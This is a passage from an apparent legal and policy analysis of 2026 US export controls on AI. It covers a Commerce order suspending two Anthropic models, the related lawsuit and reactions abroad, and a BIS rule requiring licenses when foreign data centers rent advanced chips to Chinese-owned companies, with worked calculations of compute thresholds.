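The objections seem stronger when applied to ordinary customers, and the government's position seems sound only for people who could access the weights. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because Rozenshtein did not apply the word "plausible" to the claim that simply using a model is an export.

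### The lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to Business Standard, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

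Legion's claim about harm looks exaggerated. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic turned it off, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A sudden ban on a model that companies had built into their products for a year would do far more damage. Legion's competitors also lost Fable 5 that evening, which weakens its argument that, in such a competitive field, it could never catch up after losing the model.

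Legion's legal argument was more serious. It claimed, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. This was probably Legion's best option, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials, but that protection is in the sanctions statute, which Lutnick hadn't used.

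No court ruled on the order. Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims days after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but it never challenged the export order in court. It negotiated instead, and probably got its models back sooner than it would have by suing. The government never gave up the legal claim behind the order, and the next company to get such a letter will have no judgment to cite.

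### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments learned that an American official could end their access to a model by writing to its provider. While Fable 5 was off, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that overnight cutoffs would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that build on them. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

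The order also locked out people who were trying to make the models safer. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. On June 26, the government restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 while foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting, even though a flaw in widely used software is as dangerous abroad as in the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that models like Mythos 5 can help defenders worldwide.

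The suspension would have done little immediate harm to the software company in São Paulo, which would have gone back to Opus 4.8 for less than three weeks. But the company would have learned that its access could end on a Friday evening for reasons that had nothing to do with Brazil, and its contracts probably didn't say who pays when that happens. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages that service contracts usually compensate with credits and shorter than those that let a customer leave. It suggests that customers consider requiring their AI vendors to provide a recovery plan and show that they can switch to a substitute.

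### Voluntary reviews and staged releases

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (June 2), which took a much gentler approach. It told federal agencies to design, by August 1, a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, were to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The government could have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive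 Order* (2026).

Trump's order disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Lutnick's letter then required a license for two of them. The letter didn't violate the order because Lutnick used a separate power, but it changed what "voluntary" meant to a company deciding whether to cooperate.

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed a few weeks later, in July. OpenAI had kept the model from most Americans and foreigners alike without any letter or license. Because no one had to sort users by nationality, this was much easier to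 carry out than Lutnick's order.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward under the voluntary system. Kessler answered with a fairly plain threat, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. BIS doesn't publish is-informed letters, so the public will learn that another AI company has received one only if the company or a journalist discloses it, or if a model suddenly stops working.

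## Can governments control rented computing power instead?

In June 2026 Anthropic shut out Americans along with foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart. A company that rents out a thousand AI chips has far fewer customers than Anthropic and generally knows who is paying. In November BIS targeted these companies with a rule that requires licenses for chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet.

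### Renting chips instead of buying them

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou wants 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An American seller would need a license to send them to Hangzhou, or to a data center the laboratory owned in Malaysia, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to the laboratory. The rules before November "arguably did not prevent" this, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

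Chinese companies used this route heavily. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the January 2025 rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

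A laboratory that rents chips can do much more than an API customer. It can train a model on its own data, copy the finished weights to China, and keep them after the rental ends. It can also run an open-weight model for thousands of users. The data center's operator can see how heavily the chips are being used, but it doesn't normally read the prompts, and it isn't running a model of its own that could refuse them.

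A control on rentals therefore has to work before the laboratory copies its weights home. BIS deleted its control on weights in the same rule, so no American rule written for weights covers the copying.

### The license requirement

The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP". This applies to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under American arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. The Hangzhou laboratory therefore couldn't avoid the rule by signing the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore.

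TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. For a single chip it is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where $M$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition), in trillions per second, and $b$ is the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 manages 989.5 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2 \times 989.5 \times 8 = 15{,}832$. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, and the H100s needed to reach the threshold are

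$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

so a data center can let Chinese companies use 757 of them and needs a license at 758. Newer chips reach the limit sooner. National Law Review (2026) calculated that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would exceed it, or four of the large racks that Nvidia sells with 72 chips in each.

This limit is low by earlier standards. The January 2025 rule would have let a single customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s with their servers and cooling need only about one megawatt.

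A laboratory can still do useful work below it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections between chips. On 757 H100s that run would take

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{6}}{757} \approx 3{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

or about five months. V3 came out in December 2024, and frontier models have since grown far beyond it. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, which in an earlier example took 25,000 H100s three months, would occupy 757 of them for more than eight years. So the limit leaves room for small models, experiments and fine-tuning, and would stop a laboratory from training a frontier model at a single site.

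### A Chinese laboratory in Malaysia and in Virginia

If the Hangzhou laboratory rents 600 H100s in Malaysia, it gets 9.5 million TPP, and section 744.24 requires no license. If it rents 1,000, it gets 15.8 million, and the seller of the chips needs a license if it knows about the arrangement when it ships them. If the data center already has the chips and takes on the laboratory later, the data center needs the license, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia.

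An older rule makes the size of the data center matter too. Since 2023, section 744.23 has restricted sending advanced chips to third countries "for" a company based in China. In the November rule, BIS said this restriction already covers a data center where such a company buys the computing capacity or uses more than half of it remotely. The 600 chips would be 60 percent of a data center with 1,000, so BIS would require a license even though the total is below the new threshold.

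The new section mainly affects large data centers. Under the 50 percent test alone, a data center with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than 64 times the new threshold.

| What the laboratory rents | Aggregate TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s in a Malaysian data center with 5,000 | 9.5 million | No |
| 600 H100s in a Malaysian data center with 1,000 | 9.5 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of section 744.23 |
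| 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center with 5,000 | 15.8 million | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 600 H100s in each of two large, linked data centers | 19 million | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | 15.8 million | No, by the rule's text |

BIS applies one limit to "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share computing work and copy data among themselves as a single system. Two unconnected sites that belong to different companies have separate limits, so the laboratory could rent 600 chips from each. But it would struggle to train one large model on all 1,200, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them linked.

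Law firms describe the count of computing power differently when several Chinese companies use one data center. WilmerHale describes it as the access that all companies within the rule's scope receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. If two unrelated laboratories each rent 400 H100s, their combined 12.7 million TPP requires a license under WilmerHale's description, but neither laboratory is close to the limit under Katten's.

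The last row of the table looks odd in a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. National Law Review explains that chips in a data center in the United States have never been exported, and that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A data center in Virginia could therefore rent the laboratory 1,000 chips without a license, while one in Malaysia would need a license to do the same. The company in Virginia would still need a license if it knew that it was helping with certain weapons or military intelligence work, and American officials can get records from it more easily. But BIS promised in January 2025 to treat foreign and American data centers equally, and the November rule does not.

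Chips shipped to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, whoever uses them, because BIS thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments to BIS every month. An American cloud company could therefore fill a new data center in Malaysia without a license, but it would still need one to rent 1,000 of the chips to the Hangzhou laboratory, because section 744.24 makes no exception for American operators.

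### Knowing the customer's customers

Nvidia usually doesn't know who rents a chip two years after selling it. BIS therefore expects the seller to find out from the foreign data center how it checks its customers, including whether people or companies in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

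A data center may also have to check its customers' customers, because the rule covers indirect access. It would apply, for example, if a reseller in Singapore rented 1,000 chips in Malaysia and passed the time on to the Hangzhou laboratory. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a data center to the information it now needs about these users.

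These checks are more likely to work than the questions on the encryption download pages of the 1990s, where anyone could type "yes". Renting 758 H100s costs about $1.1 million a month at a rough market price of $2 an hour each. Few customers spend that much, and a data center operator can insist on meeting them and seeing their accounts. A customer with a hidden Chinese owner can still pass the checks, as can a laboratory that splits its order among front companies at separate sites. The operator also loses a large customer if it checks too closely, although it now risks losing its supply of chips if it checks too little.

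Earlier in November, before the rule appeared, Nvidia told its data center customers that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That is nearly the same threshold as in BIS's reading of section 744.23, so Nvidia may have known about the reading in advance. A data center that followed Nvidia's instruction could still be far over the limit in section 744.24.

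### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

BIS excluded computing power that Chinese companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, such as the next video in an app. The supplier must report the arrangement. A cluster that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night doesn't qualify, and neither does any system that generates text, images or software. The exclusion would suit a company like ByteDance, whose main apps depend on recommendations. But Katten points out that BIS contradicted this exclusion in the introduction to the rule, where it wrote that data centers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

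The same 90 days apply to data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule took effect. They have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. BIS had been more lenient in May 2026, when it told genuine data center operators that, until further notice, they didn't have to stop using chips they already had, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the November rule leaves important questions open about which existing arrangements get the 90 days.

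### Was renting to Chinese companies already illegal?

BIS's reading of section 744.23 implies that some data centers have been part of violations since 2023. BIS wrote that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them at length.

BIS has a reasonable case when one Chinese company uses the whole data center. If a Malaysian firm buys 1,000 chips because the Hangzhou laboratory has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say the firm bought them for the laboratory. The case is weaker when the company uses 51 percent, because nobody could derive that figure from the word "for".

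BIS's own conduct also counts against its reading. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should deal with rented computing power, including cloud services used to train AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). It would have had less reason to ask if it had just restricted such rentals. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers was a red flag for weapons or military intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS would have had little need for a red flag if the rental itself required a license. But the 2023 question was about rentals in general, so BIS could reply that it had never doubted that the extreme cases were covered.

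### Does BIS have the authority?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out a chip does not move any item, and BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, which appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide on chips they already own.

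BIS has strong legal authority when someone ships a chip. It has long required licenses based on what the buyer will do with an item, and its old condition on exported fast computers restricted remote use in the same way. Its authority is weaker when a Malaysian data center takes on a Chinese customer years after buying its chips. The EAR count a change in an item's end use as a transfer, but the chips stay in the same rack, with the same owner, doing the same kind of calculation, so BIS has to argue that a new customer makes it a new end use.

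BIS's position is weakest for a data center that was already serving the Hangzhou laboratory when the rule took effect and continues as before, because it has exported or transferred nothing since. WilmerHale notes that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the required license would lift. The threat of future export restrictions may still work, because a data center that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to apply for a license, whether or not a court would require one.

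BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle much of this by extending ECRA to cover access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026, which went to the Senate. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

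WilmerHale infers that BIS supported the bill because it thought it needed a new statute. That would weaken the case that BIS already has this power, but an agency can also back a bill to remove doubts about a power it believes it has. WilmerHale also infers that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

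A court may never decide the question. Companies have few ways to challenge a decision made under ECRA, and the foreign data centers with the best arguments depend on American chips. As with the June order, the companies affected have more to gain from negotiating than from suing.

### Does serving a finished model count?

The rule also covers some cases where the Chinese company never rents a chip. According to Katten, it applies when a data center's customer from another country trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or "provides models to" one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) likewise describes the rule as covering remote access used to train or supply models that go to such companies. If a Singapore company trains a model on 1,000 rented H100s in Malaysia and sells the weights to the Hangzhou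 laboratory, the data center is over the threshold and needs a license.

It is harder to say whether answering the laboratory's questions through an API also "provides" it with a model. On a narrow reading it does not, because the laboratory receives only text. But the Singapore company could then keep the weights in Malaysia and sell the laboratory all of the model's output, giving it most of what the rule is meant to deny it. Section 744.24 covers access provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and chips set aside for one such customer fit those words well. The exclusion for recommender systems also suggests that BIS meant to cover running models as well as training them, because recommender systems mostly need large amounts of rented computing power after they are trained.

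For an ordinary API with many customers, the threshold may matter more than the wording. Take the roughly 300 billion tokens that, on the earlier guess, Alibaba collected from Claude between May and July 2026. Over 92 days, that is

$$\frac{3.0 \times 10^{11}}{7.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}} \approx 38{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

If a server with eight H100s produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, this takes 19 servers, or 152 chips, with a combined 2.4 million TPP, a fifth of the threshold. The server speed is another guess, since it depends heavily on the model. Even the largest campaign Anthropic described would probably have stayed under the limit if a foreign data center had served it.

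That calculation counts only the computing power Alibaba's requests used. An official could instead count every chip those requests might reach, and a popular service would then pass the threshold with its first Chinese business customer. That reading would require a license for many foreign data centers that serve AI models, however little their Chinese customers used, so BIS seems unlikely to have intended it. To be safe, a provider can send Chinese companies' requests to a data center in the United States or, as Anthropic already does, refuse to serve those companies.

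### What changes for an API customer

The software company in São Paulo can use an American model over the internet as it did before. Brazil isn't in Country Group D:5, and the rule doesn't restrict which models an American provider may offer to a Brazilian customer, whether the model runs in Virginia or in the provider's own data center in São Paulo.

The rule would affect the company if it wanted to stop depending on an American provider. To run an open-weight model in its own office, it might order a server with eight H200s, which total about 127,000 TPP, or around 1 percent of the threshold for remote access. The order would still need a license, because Brazil is one of the five countries where the chips themselves require one. In November, BIS removed the January 2025 rule's exception for small orders, according to Holland & Knight. Unless another exception applies, the seller would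 have to apply to BIS and wait. A Brazilian company that wants to rent chips nearby may also find that American cloud companies can expand more easily than local ones.

The rule also does not cover a Chinese-owned company that uses an API from Virginia, so only the provider's terms prohibit that use. The Hangzhou laboratory could keep collecting an American model's answers through resellers. But it needs chips to train a student model on those answers, and it can no longer count on renting them in Malaysia. The rule may therefore hinder large-scale distillation more than restrictions on API accounts have, unless the laboratory rents its chips in the United States.
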